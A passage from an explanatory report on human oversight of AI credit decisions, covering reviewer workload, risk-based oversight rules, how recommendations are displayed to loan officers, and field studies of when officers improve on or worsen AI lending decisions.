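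On balance, having a person review every refusal makes sense where refusals are few or the consequences are severe, as with a home loan. For small consumer loans, it seems better to review refusals near the cut-off, every refusal where the applicant offers new facts, and a random sample of the rest. If reviews depended only on applicants offering new facts, they would favour those who know what to say.

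Even a careful review can't show which refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, a lender has to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. At a 15% probability of default, each of these loans loses €220 on average, so 100 would cost about €22,000. That may be a fair price for evidence about the cut-off, but the lender should be wary of including people whom a default would badly hurt.

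### How many files can officers review?

The lender with 20,000 memos a year has 80 to review each working day. If each review takes half an hour, that is 40 hours of work a day. Seven officers who each have six hours a day for reviews can provide 42 hours, which looks sufficient.

A team of seven officers would be slow in practice. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a review team as a single queue with random arrivals. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. Adding an eighth officer lowers ρ from about 95% to about 83% and the ratio from 20 to 5, which cuts the average wait by more than three-quarters. The wait also grows when review times vary widely, and at 100% capacity the queue grows without limit.

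Sending only 30% of files to officers, or 24 a day, reduces the work to 12 hours a day at 30 minutes per file. Two officers would then be at full capacity, so the lender needs three. But if these files take 45 minutes each because they are the hard ones, the work rises to 18 hours and three officers are at full capacity too.

When there are too few officers, each review delays the files behind it, which raises its true cost. If that cost is €60 instead of €40, the band where review is worth its cost in the first example shrinks from 6.7%–50% to 10%–25%. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, overloaded reviewers who act rationally also narrow their checks to the riskiest drafts, and they spend less time on each. In one simulation, risky drafts became more common and the level of risk at which a reviewer would check a draft rose from about 11% to 33%. These results come from a model, not from observing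 reviewers, but they suggest that a lender should decide openly which files to leave unreviewed rather than leave that choice to tired officers.

Assigning cases more carefully can help the same staff make slightly better decisions. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) allocated suspected fraud cases according to each analyst's likely errors and workload limit. In tests with simulated analysts, this reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

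Lonkar would treat review capacity as a hard limit. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the number of reviews within their limits, the system does not qualify to decide cases alone, and the lender should not loosen the limits after seeing the test results.

### Matching oversight to risk

A lender also needs a minimum form of oversight for each system, regardless of the calculations for individual files. *AI and Human Oversight* proposes rating a system by how much its output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Seriousness includes the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of noticing the error in time.

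| Influence and consequence | Resulting risk | Oversight required |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | Human in command |
| One high, the other medium | Medium-high | Human in the loop |
| Both medium, or one high and the other low | Medium | Human in the loop or on the loop |
| One medium, the other low | Low-medium | Human on the loop |
| Both low | Low | Human on the loop |

A human in command keeps primary authority over both decisions and how the lender uses the system, a broader role than approving each output or monitoring the system from outside.

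The scheme is easy to use but imprecise where lenders most need precision. Medium risk fits two forms of oversight. In the worked example, bank loan approval rates high on both scales and so requires a human in command, but according to an earlier passage, credit approval typically needs a human in the loop. The scheme also gives the whole system a single rating, so an applicant with a 1% risk of default gets the same oversight as one with a 12% risk.

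Singapore's central bank proposed a test based on impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance covers both the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. This could repeat the circular reasoning in the US approach, where an officer's signature lowers the risk rating that should determine how much the officer must do. The final guidelines let institutions apply the expectations in proportion to risk and phase them in, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

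The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) aims to prevent a favourable rating on one factor from cancelling out a bad rating on another. It lets lenders choose between a human in the loop, a human on the loop and other arrangements. Whichever they choose, it calls for people to review the model's outputs and decisions periodically for anomalies, and for lenders to use overrides, incidents and near misses to improve the arrangement.

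## What the officer is shown, and in what order

The layout of the screen can change an officer's decision. The lender chooses whether to show the model's reasons, how finely to report its score, whether the officer must judge the application before seeing the advice, and whether contrary evidence and failed checks stay visible. There are good experiments with loan officers on reasons and scores, but most of the evidence on the other two choices comes from other fields.

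### Reasons, and data to check them against

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Applications came with either 12 standard items, such as income and payment history, or about 70, which added things like online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant went to malls or hospitals. Some officers also saw an explanation of the algorithm's decision. W. P. Carey News' *Better together*, an article from Lu's business school at Arizona State University, gives these default rates:

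| Who decided | Data on each applicant | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it used AI | Not stated | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | About 70 items | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone | About 70 items | 5.2% |
| Officers with the algorithm and its reasons | About 70 items | 3.1% |

Officers improved on the algorithm only when they had both the larger set of data and the reasons for its recommendations. Lu and Zhang found that having both made officers rethink cases and connect unfamiliar items with others they had overlooked. Some of these connections corrected the algorithm's mistakes. The rethinking also narrowed a gap between men and women that was partly caused by the algorithm's heavy reliance on online gaming data.

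A default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, so a strict officer can lower it by turning away good borrowers. If the number of loans stayed the same, a fall of 2.1 percentage points would be worth about €143 per loan, because replacing a default with a repaid loan is worth €6,800 in the earlier example. That is well above the €40 cost of a review, but for a loan a tenth of the size, the gain would be only €14. The officers may therefore have made better decisions than the algorithm without covering the cost of their time, especially on very small loans.

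Lu and Zhang ran another field experiment with Hongchang Wang, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025). Its four conditions varied whether officers had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four, officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone, according to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. That is hard to reconcile with the microloan result, where officers helped in only one combination. Both experiments support showing reasons alongside rich information, but they leave it unclear how much an officer can add when either is missing.

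Showing officers the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. They tended to override at the right moment when the reasons contradicted each other. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases that it got wrong. In an invented example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and ten years of punctual payments among its main factors. An officer shown only the recommendation could not see that mismatch.

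Too much disagreement made decisions worse, which can happen when an officer overrides more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. An officer who overrides six wrong recommendations and two correct ones reduces the total to six errors. An officer who overrides nine wrong recommendations and 21 correct ones catches more of the algorithm's mistakes but raises the total to 22.

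Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that differences between how officers and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not make the collaboration more valuable. A lender therefore gains little from telling officers to be sceptical in general. In Lu's account, the good overrides were mostly approvals of qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, and they did not significantly increase bad approvals.

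### When reasons persuade people of wrong answers

Reasons can also make bad advice more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied more on a language model's answer when it came with an explanation, even if the answer was wrong. Inconsistencies in the explanation could reduce this overreliance, much as contradictory reasons helped the loan officers. Clickable sources worked better, increasing reliance on correct answers and reducing it on incorrect ones.

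A wrong recommendation with a tidy explanation is dangerous for a lender. If an agent reads a yearly total as monthly pay, everything it then writes about affordability can follow logically from that mistake. The officer needs a link to the payslip to catch the error, because further reasoning would repeat it.

An explanation may also conflict with the officer's own beliefs. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) uses loan default as an example. An officer may think that low income causes default, while the algorithm's output suggests that time in the current job matters more. The explanation makes this conflict more noticeable, and in a field experiment it affected the quality of people's decisions. The officer may then judge whether the algorithm's output sounds right in general, when the useful question is whether it fits this applicant.

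Recruiting News Network describes a working paper by Chan, which found that people may avoid explanations that make a decision harder or more uncomfortable. If officers have to click a button to see the explanation, those who most need it may be the ones who don't click.

A plain list of the model's inputs can help with a different problem. The special issue's editors summarise three experiments on demand forecasting by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they knew something the algorithm did not. Suppose an officer always gives the two predictions equal weight, and the cut-off for refusal is an 11.8% chance of default. For the man with the severance pay, the model's estimate is 60%, while the officer, who has seen the severance agreement, estimates 4%. The average is 32%, so the officer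 still refuses him. On an ordinary file, where the officer has no extra information, the model's estimate is 6% and the officer's hunch is 20%. The average is 13%, so the officer refuses a good loan.

In those experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the mistake. An officer who can see that the model counts salary but not severance pay has reason to depart far from its recommendation, while one who knows nothing beyond the listed inputs has reason to leave it alone. A list of inputs gives much less information than a full explanation, and is harder to mistake for an argument for the recommendation.

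### Why a less detailed score can work better

An exact probability contains more information than a message that the applicant is above or below a cut-off, so a perfectly rational officer would never do worse with the probability. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether real loan specialists do worse with it. "Coarsening" means reporting a score in fewer bands, and "calibrated" here means putting the boundaries in the right places.

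The participants were 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each made 50 decisions on simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five displays. They saw the loan amount and repayments, the applicant's age, income and months in the job, and three outside credit scores. They earned $0.10 for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who repaid on time or refusing someone who did not.

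| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AI score above or below 50% | 74% |
| Exact AI probability of repayment | 70% |
| AI score above or below 30% | 69% |
| No AI | 68% |
| AI score above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% message beat the exact probability by four percentage points, or about three after allowing for differences between the applications. It beat having no AI by six points, while the exact probability was not significantly better than no AI. Decisions with the 50% message took 42.6 seconds per application, about 7% faster than with the exact probability.

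To see why less detail can help, suppose a specialist reads a file and puts the chance of repayment at 40%, while the AI puts it at 60%. The AI has already used everything in the file, so 60% is the better estimate and the right decision is to approve. But 66% of all applicants repaid, which makes both figures slightly bad news. A specialist who treats them as separate pieces of evidence counts the same bad news twice. In odds (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying), the calculation is

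0.67 × 1.5 ÷ 1.94 ≈ 0.52,

where 0.67 comes from the specialist, 1.5 from the AI and 1.94 from the average applicant. Odds of 0.52 mean a 34% chance of repayment, so the specialist refuses.

Suppose the specialist sees the message "above 50%" instead of 60%, and applicants in this group have an average repayment chance of 80%. The same faulty calculation then gives 58%, and the specialist approves. Grouping the doubtful case with stronger ones offsets the double-counting.

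The grouping can also lead to wrong decisions. If the specialist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 95%, a specialist who sees the exact number reaches a combined estimate of 71% and correctly approves, while one who sees only the message reaches 34% and refuses. The experiment is needed because theory cannot settle whether the gains outweigh the losses. The answer may also depend on the people and the task, since Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which coarser scores did not help.

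A lender should not copy the 50% boundary, which suited an experiment that rewarded both kinds of correct decision equally. In the earlier loan example, a default costs far more than a missed profit, so the message should change at an 11.8% chance of default, or an 88.2% chance of repayment. A badly placed boundary loses the benefit, as happened with the 30% and 70% messages.

A bigger limitation is that the specialists knew nothing the AI did not. Following the AI every time would have been right in 82% of cases, eight points better than the specialists did with the best display, so the message helped mainly by getting them to agree with a better forecaster. We can infer little from this about an officer who has met the applicant and may know something the AI does not.

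An officer with soft information may need more than a single boundary. The officer in the earlier routing example could usefully change the decision only when the predicted chance of default was between about 4.3% and 21%. If shown only "below 11.8%", this officer cannot tell whether the model's estimate is 2%, where a bad impression should make no difference, or 10%, where it should lead to a refusal. Three bands with boundaries at 4.3% and 21% would separate these two cases. US mortgage lenders already receive something similar from automated underwriting systems, which sort loans into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test three bands, so the idea that they would help remains a reasonable guess.

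Finely graded scores can also make a model look more precise than it is. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), two models each sorted applicants to a selective college into ten ranked groups, and 73% of applicants fell into a different group under one model than under the other. An officer who treats the sixth group as clearly safer than the fifth may be reacting to the choice of model. Wider bands make such differences less common, but an applicant near a boundary can still change bands when the bank refits its model.

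Lenders cannot rely on officers to choose the display that works best for them. At the end of the loan experiment, 69 specialists chose the exact probability, 45 chose a message with a single boundary and 35 chose no AI. Only 31% of those who chose the message had earned the most with that kind of display.

### Asking for a judgement first

Making officers judge a file before they see the recommendation should give them a chance to form their own view. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without AI were right 33% of the time, compared with 49% for those who could consult ChatGPT from the start and 67% for those who could first answer alone.

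These differences are large, but ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so anyone who copied them would have scored 100%. People who could answer first consulted it about twice as often and went from 38% correct on their own to 67% with its help. The experiment therefore shows that trying a problem first can make people use good advice more. A lender also needs to know whether trying first helps officers reject bad advice, which the experiment could not test.

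Other studies suggest that showing officers the recommendation later would reduce its influence but not remove it. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who saw a misleading number before the background information gave estimates closer to that number than people who saw it afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who made their own assessment before seeing the AI's still moved about halfway towards it on average, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. An officer who moved halfway would go from a first estimate of 10% to 15% after seeing a recommendation based on an estimate of 20%.

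The evidence from lending is less encouraging. Dreyfuss and Hoong showed the AI's output before the application in a random 10% of cases and found no systematic effect on decisions. That group had roughly 600 AI-assisted cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points, but a large effect seems unlikely for this kind of task.

Judging first could also make an officer stubborn. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgement, although one study found that clinicians moved towards an algorithm's advice even when they had strongly disagreed with it. It may be safer to ask the officer for a provisional view, and the facts that would change it, than for a firm decision that the officer then has to reverse.

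The best reason to ask for the officer's view before showing the recommendation may be to learn what the officer does not know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time after seeing it. When correct answers earned money, people who saw the advice still declined only 7% of the time, though they became more willing to override it. An officer who would have asked for another payslip may therefore accept a recommendation without noticing that the file is incomplete.

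When a file needs human judgement, it seems worth asking the officer for a provisional answer and any missing information before showing the AI's recommendation. The officer has to read the file anyway, so this adds little work, and the lender gains a record of what the officer thought before the AI could influence it. For routine files, where the officer knows nothing beyond the model's data, the evidence for this step is weak.

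### Keeping doubts visible in a drafted memo

A memo gives the officer an argument that they would have to work out themselves if they saw only a score. Research on language models' explanations suggests that this will make officers more willing to follow the recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. This evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments compared loan officers who saw a drafted memo with others who saw only a score for the same applications.

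Polishing the memo could make bad advice harder to catch. In both the lending experiment and the language-model study, people caught bad advice partly by noticing that it contradicted itself. A check that sends a memo back until all its sentences agree removes that clue. The memo can be readable and arithmetically correct and still show conflicting evidence, such as "payslip shows €3,100 a month; salary deposits average €2,500".

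Loan officers seem to make good use of such warnings. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Miao Liu, 2020) compared officers at a small-business lender with a machine learning model. The model was much better at using the recorded data, while the officers used only a few of the useful items and concentrated on striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow. But they treated these as red flags that showed them where to look for soft information. A jump in a shop's takings might lead an officer to ask the owner about a new contract, which could not be inferred from the existing file.

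This supports showing an officer a few important doubts beside the figures they affect. A lender could put at the top the best evidence against the recommendation and any conflicts that might change the decision, and leave misspelt names in the log.

Officers may also need to see the applicant's own words. The May 2026 slides *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age* measure soft information as what a borrower's text adds to the structured data, and report that language models reduce it. The slides cover borrowers' texts, not bank memos, but a memo that paraphrases an applicant's letter could lose the same information. A link to the original letter would solve that problem unless the applicant wrote it with a chatbot, in which case the officer may learn more from a phone call.

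## Whether officers improve on AI recommendations

Officers who change an AI recommendation sometimes make a better lending decision and sometimes a worse one. Studies of real lending suggest they help most with borrowers about whom the model has little data. They do the most damage when their pay rewards the wrong thing or when a borrower's finances are complicated. The evidence is uneven, partly because some of the best studies compare people with a machine that replaced them rather than one that advised them.

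### Replacing the underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the machine or to a person. It assigned about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, and they produced roughly 140,000 loans.

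These were risky borrowers, who paid about 19% interest and defaulted more than a fifth of the time. The lender's profit was 26.4% of the money it invested on loans that people underwrote, and 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) higher on loans the machine underwrote. The machine's borrowers also defaulted 1.6 points (6.8%) less often, even though they paid 0.44 points more interest. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated part of the profit. But among the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed, the profit gap was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

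The machine was fairly simple. It used a regression equation with inputs such as credit score and income, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the people's results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. A loan counted as complex if a model was likely to make a large error in predicting whether it would default. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the machine's profit advantage at 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, and at 1.8 points for everyone else.

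One explanation is that people struggle to combine many facts at once, and tiers don't help them much. Suppose one borrower only just qualifies for a tier on credit score, income and debt, while another qualifies easily on all three. Both get the same interest rate, but an equation would combine the first borrower's three weaknesses into a higher rate.

Another explanation is pay. The lender had to bid against other lenders for each loan. If a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. Only the human underwriters' loans clustered just below 125%. After three years, the machine's loans just below that limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters'.

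In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) notes that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on their loans' performance. Indarte adds that complex loans may be easier to manipulate. If so, the wider gap on complex loans could be further evidence of bad incentives rather than of weaker ability, and the lender might have been able to close part of the gap by changing how it paid underwriters.

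The experiment is excellent evidence that a machine can profitably replace this kind of underwriter, but much weaker evidence about human oversight, because the underwriters never saw the machine's recommendations. Car loans may also leave less room for soft information than small-business loans, and Indarte asks whether the machine would have done as well on the latter.

### Wrongful refusals leave no record

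The lack of repayment data on refused applicants also distorts comparisons of officers with AI. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because refused applicants never get the label "repaid" or "defaulted".

Suppose an officer approves 700 of 1,000 applicants. A model would have refused 50 of those 700 and approved 50 of the 300 whom the officer refused. The lender knows how many of the officer's 50 defaulted, but not how many of the model's 50 would have, because they never received loans. A researcher might estimate their default rate from approved applicants with the same recorded data, say 5%. But the officer may have refused these applicants because they could not explain a recent lawsuit, and their default rate might have been 20%. Using 5% assumes that the officer knew nothing beyond the recorded data, which is what the comparison is supposed to test.

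Random assignment largely solves this problem for the car lender. Jansen and colleagues could not follow refused applicants either, but the machine and the people received similar applications, and each made about the same number of loans. The machine therefore did not lower its default rate just by turning more people away. Its higher interest rates also don't seem to have lost the lender much business. The experiment still doesn't show which refused applicants would have repaid, and Indarte notes that without data on those applicants, outsiders cannot fully check that the random assignment worked.

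A lender that assigns applications to officers at random can learn a little more by comparing strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applications. The strict officer approves 600, of which 24 default, and the lenient officer approves 800, of which 48 default. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the 200 extra loans led to 24 defaults, a rate of 12%. That is just above the 11.8% break-even rate in the earlier loan example, so the strict officer's extra refusals were about right. This method can't estimate the default rate among applicants whom every officer refuses.

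### Letting lenders adjust the score

In *Machine + Man* (2019; journal version 2020), Costello, Down and Mehta tested what happens when people can adjust a machine's advice more easily. Their experiment covered 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The Credit2B platform used a neural network to give these companies a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer.

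The researchers and the platform designed a slider that started at the recommended limit and let a company raise or lower it. They gave it to a random half of the companies and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. These companies' departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more than those of the companies without the slider. The companies with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts.

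Customers' later payments and credit scores improved more at companies with the slider. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. This suggests that a supplier's soft information about a small customer becomes less useful once the customer's activity is online and a model can use it.

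For customers whom several suppliers were competing to win, the slider made credit risk worse but led to a larger increase in future orders. A supplier may sensibly accept more risk to win a good customer, although a lender that judged these decisions only by late payments would call them mistakes. A model that predicts only late payment leaves out the benefit of winning the customer. Whether the added risk was worthwhile depends on the profit from the new orders.

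The companies without the slider could still ignore the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It also ran fairly briefly, and supplier credit, unlike a bank loan, is short-term and comes with a sale of goods. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in most lending data because the platform pools records from many suppliers, and a customer that one supplier cuts off may still have a payment history with another.

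### Officers who overturn the AI's refusals

At many banks, AI now makes a recommendation and an officer decides. A Chinese small-business lender provides evidence on this arrangement. The company relied on officers alone until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates stopped the AI from setting high enough rates for risky borrowers. The company also wanted to reach more small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more.

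In the process described in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who usually meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

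The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. On average, the officers set a credit limit of about 162,000 yuan, compared with the AI's 127,000, and gave borrowers lower interest rates and longer terms.

Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers added an average of 0.209% of the amount borrowed, or about 209 yuan per 100,000. They improved on the AI's result for 57% of the loans and did worse on 43%. After the researchers capped the most extreme values, the largest loss was 23.6% of the amount borrowed and the largest gain was 11.4%.

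The average is too uncertain to show that officers help, because it depends on what would have happened to the money that the AI refused to lend. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent it to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. Using the AI's own suggested rates instead would raise the AI's average rate from 16.39% to 18.15%, which would increase its estimated profit and reduce the officers' contribution. But nobody knows how many borrowers would have accepted those rates, whereas the car lender's machine set higher rates that were tested in real bidding.

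Lending more also raises the officers' estimated contribution. The estimate assumes that a borrower with half the credit limit would borrow half as much and repay equally well. When an officer doubles the limit of a borrower who repays, it therefore attributes most of the additional profit to the officer. Average profit per loan was about 9% higher than under the AI's terms, but the average credit limit was 27% higher. If the company could have lent the additional money to someone else, the officers contributed less than estimated. The estimate also omits the officers' pay, including pay for time spent on applications they refused.

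Above all, the study cannot show whether officers picked safer borrowers, because the company had too few loan losses to study. Losses are rare because its collectors press hard for repayment and may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, and because China has no personal bankruptcy. A lender elsewhere might lose far more on the same decisions. The profit figures also leave out the harm these collection methods do to borrowers.

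Selective labels also remain a problem because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applications. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI has approved, so the missing cases should mostly be ones that both refused. These cases don't affect the comparison between the officers and the AI, but they could include good borrowers. Outcomes are available for applicants whom the AI rejected but officers approved. Their loans earned less than those that both approved, but the study does not establish how many the officers were right to approve.

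### What helped and what hurt

The study is more useful for showing when officers do better or worse. The table shows how much an officer's contribution differs between loans with and without each feature, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Feature of the loan or decision | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
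| Officer explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discusses the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
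| Employee handling the application is in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Decision falls close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Decision falls in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Officers can learn most of the positive features in conversation. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A model may treat growing debt as a warning, but the officer knew why the debt had grown and that it should stop growing. Other officers recorded that a son or daughter was willing to help repay the loan, though they still had to judge whether to believe the promise.

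The evidence of harm from personal ties is especially convincing because the company assigned applications at random, so whether an officer got a borrower from the same province was largely chance. The harm from such a tie was more than twice the benefit from the most valuable kind of soft information, even though a tie could in principle give the officer useful knowledge.

Approval targets were also harmful. The company displayed each officer's progress toward them on a screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes to the AI's terms. Distance may have mattered because officers were supposed to visit and monitor the employees who prepared applications, and remote areas were harder to reach.

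The largest effect came from borrowers with other loans. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, since the officers' screen marked these cases and the AI should be better at analysing them. One officer told the researchers that more than ten years' experience gave officers better judgement than the model. But the officers may have found these cases difficult, as the car lender's underwriters did with complex loans. Asking for documents again is also weak evidence of aversion, because it could be careful checking. The effect of these repeat requests was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other features.

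The evidence that incentives did harm is stronger than the evidence that soft information helped. An officer who wanted to make a larger loan may have written more comments to justify it, and the larger loan would then have raised the estimated profit even if the comments contained nothing useful. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would have taken the same amount under the AI, up to the limit it set. Only two of the five signs of soft information still had a statistically significant benefit, but the harm from shared origins, remote areas and falling behind colleagues remained. The researchers consider this assumption unrealistic, because people with higher limits do borrow more.

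All these effects are averages. Each feature, even combined with the month, industry and officer, explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation in results, so the table would be a poor guide to whether a particular decision was wrong.

### When officers had to answer for defaults

On 1 July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers. Until then, it had no formal policy and did not explicitly consider the quality of their loans. Under the new policy, half of an officer's evaluation depended on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year:

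| Feature | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Officers who had to answer for defaults seem to have made better use of what they learned about families and businesses, and to have favoured people from their own province less. But they did even worse on borrowers with several loans, and rushed decisions became more costly. This may be because fear of blame made them trust their own judgement more and work harder on each case, which tired them. They also still felt pressure to keep up with colleagues, which is not surprising because half the evaluation still rewarded the number of approvals.

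The new policy may not have caused all these changes, since it applied to every officer at once, leaving no comparison group. Around the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, which could also have reduced favouritism. The officers also had six more months of experience with the AI. The study excluded loans with money still outstanding, which probably removed more loans from the later months.

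### A second look at the interest rate

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) studied human review at LendingClub, the US platform whose loans *CredWise* used. LendingClub's algorithm set an interest rate, and the company then randomly chose some borrowers for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's decision. Woo and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

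Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The rate increases helped predict who would default, after accounting for the algorithm's assessment. That could mean reviewers had spotted risky borrowers, or that higher payments had pushed borrowers into default. Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate these explanations, and concluded that the increases mainly reflected risk the algorithm had missed.

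This is evidence that a reviewer can add useful information even on ordinary consumer loans. Woo and colleagues attribute this to people interpreting the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification may also give reviewers new information, such as a payslip that contradicts the income on the application. A lender could get some of that benefit from an automatic document check.

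LendingClub selected only some borrowers for verification at random, and verified others because their applications required it. If something suspicious triggered those checks, these borrowers could have been riskier than others with the same recorded profile. The selective labels problem also remains, since only borrowers who received a loan could default. The study therefore shows that reviewers could identify some borrowers who deserved a higher price, but not whether they could identify good applicants who would otherwise be wrongly refused. Woo and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also have raised some prices simply out of caution, in which case some safe borrowers paid too much.

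### Advice with a banker's approval

Human involvement can change how people respond to advice without improving the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice about investing in personal loans. Bankers saw the advice an AI model produced and had the final say. They changed the kind of advice customers received, but its average quality did not fall.

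Customers made a first investment decision, received advice and then made a final decision. They followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. It made no significant difference whether the bank said a banker had worked with AI or mentioned only the banker. A further online experiment indicated that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, and found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought it was better.

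The customers gained because the advice was good, but the same trust could lead people to follow bad advice. These customers were investors, not loan applicants, so the result may not fully apply to lending. Still, a lender should not treat an applicant's confidence in an officer's decision as evidence that the officer improved it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether the officer knows something the model does not. The suppliers improved on the model only for firms with little public information, and the Chinese officers did better when they recorded facts from a conversation. The experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu partly fits this pattern, because officers who had rich information and the algorithm's reasons were more selective in overriding it. By contrast, the loan specialists who saw only data the AI already had would have done better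 to follow it every time.

Even an experienced manager may add less private knowledge than a bank expects. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans where a scorecard gave each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager then set the final one. An algorithm predicted the final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, and the managers seemed to use less discretion over time. This suggests that a manager's final adjustment seldom depends on anything beyond what is already in the file. However, the file included assessments of qualities such as a company's management, which people still had to make. The algorithm also predicted the managers' ratings rather than whether borrowers would repay, so it could have copied the managers' mistakes.

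Pay and targets affect how officers use their knowledge. The car underwriters were paid for each contract and made loans just below the limit above which the price would have risen. The Chinese officers did worse when they were behind on approvals. A bank may blame poor overrides on its officers' judgement when the officers are responding sensibly to their targets. The change in July 2024 suggests that evaluating officers on defaults can help. But a lender that counts only defaults gives officers a reason to refuse good borrowers, because those mistakes never appear in the records.

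Workload limits how much an officer can learn about an applicant. The Chinese officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, about three per working day, in addition to the applications they refused. That left time for a half-hour meeting with each applicant. An officer who has to decide 30 applications a day would need 15 hours for such meetings, and without them would have little information beyond the data the AI has already used. Even with the meetings, the Chinese officers lost much of their advantage when they were busy. In the second half of 2024, evidence of family support was associated with a gain of 0.79 points, and deciding in the busiest hours with a loss of 0.60 points.

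## Whether human review prevents discrimination

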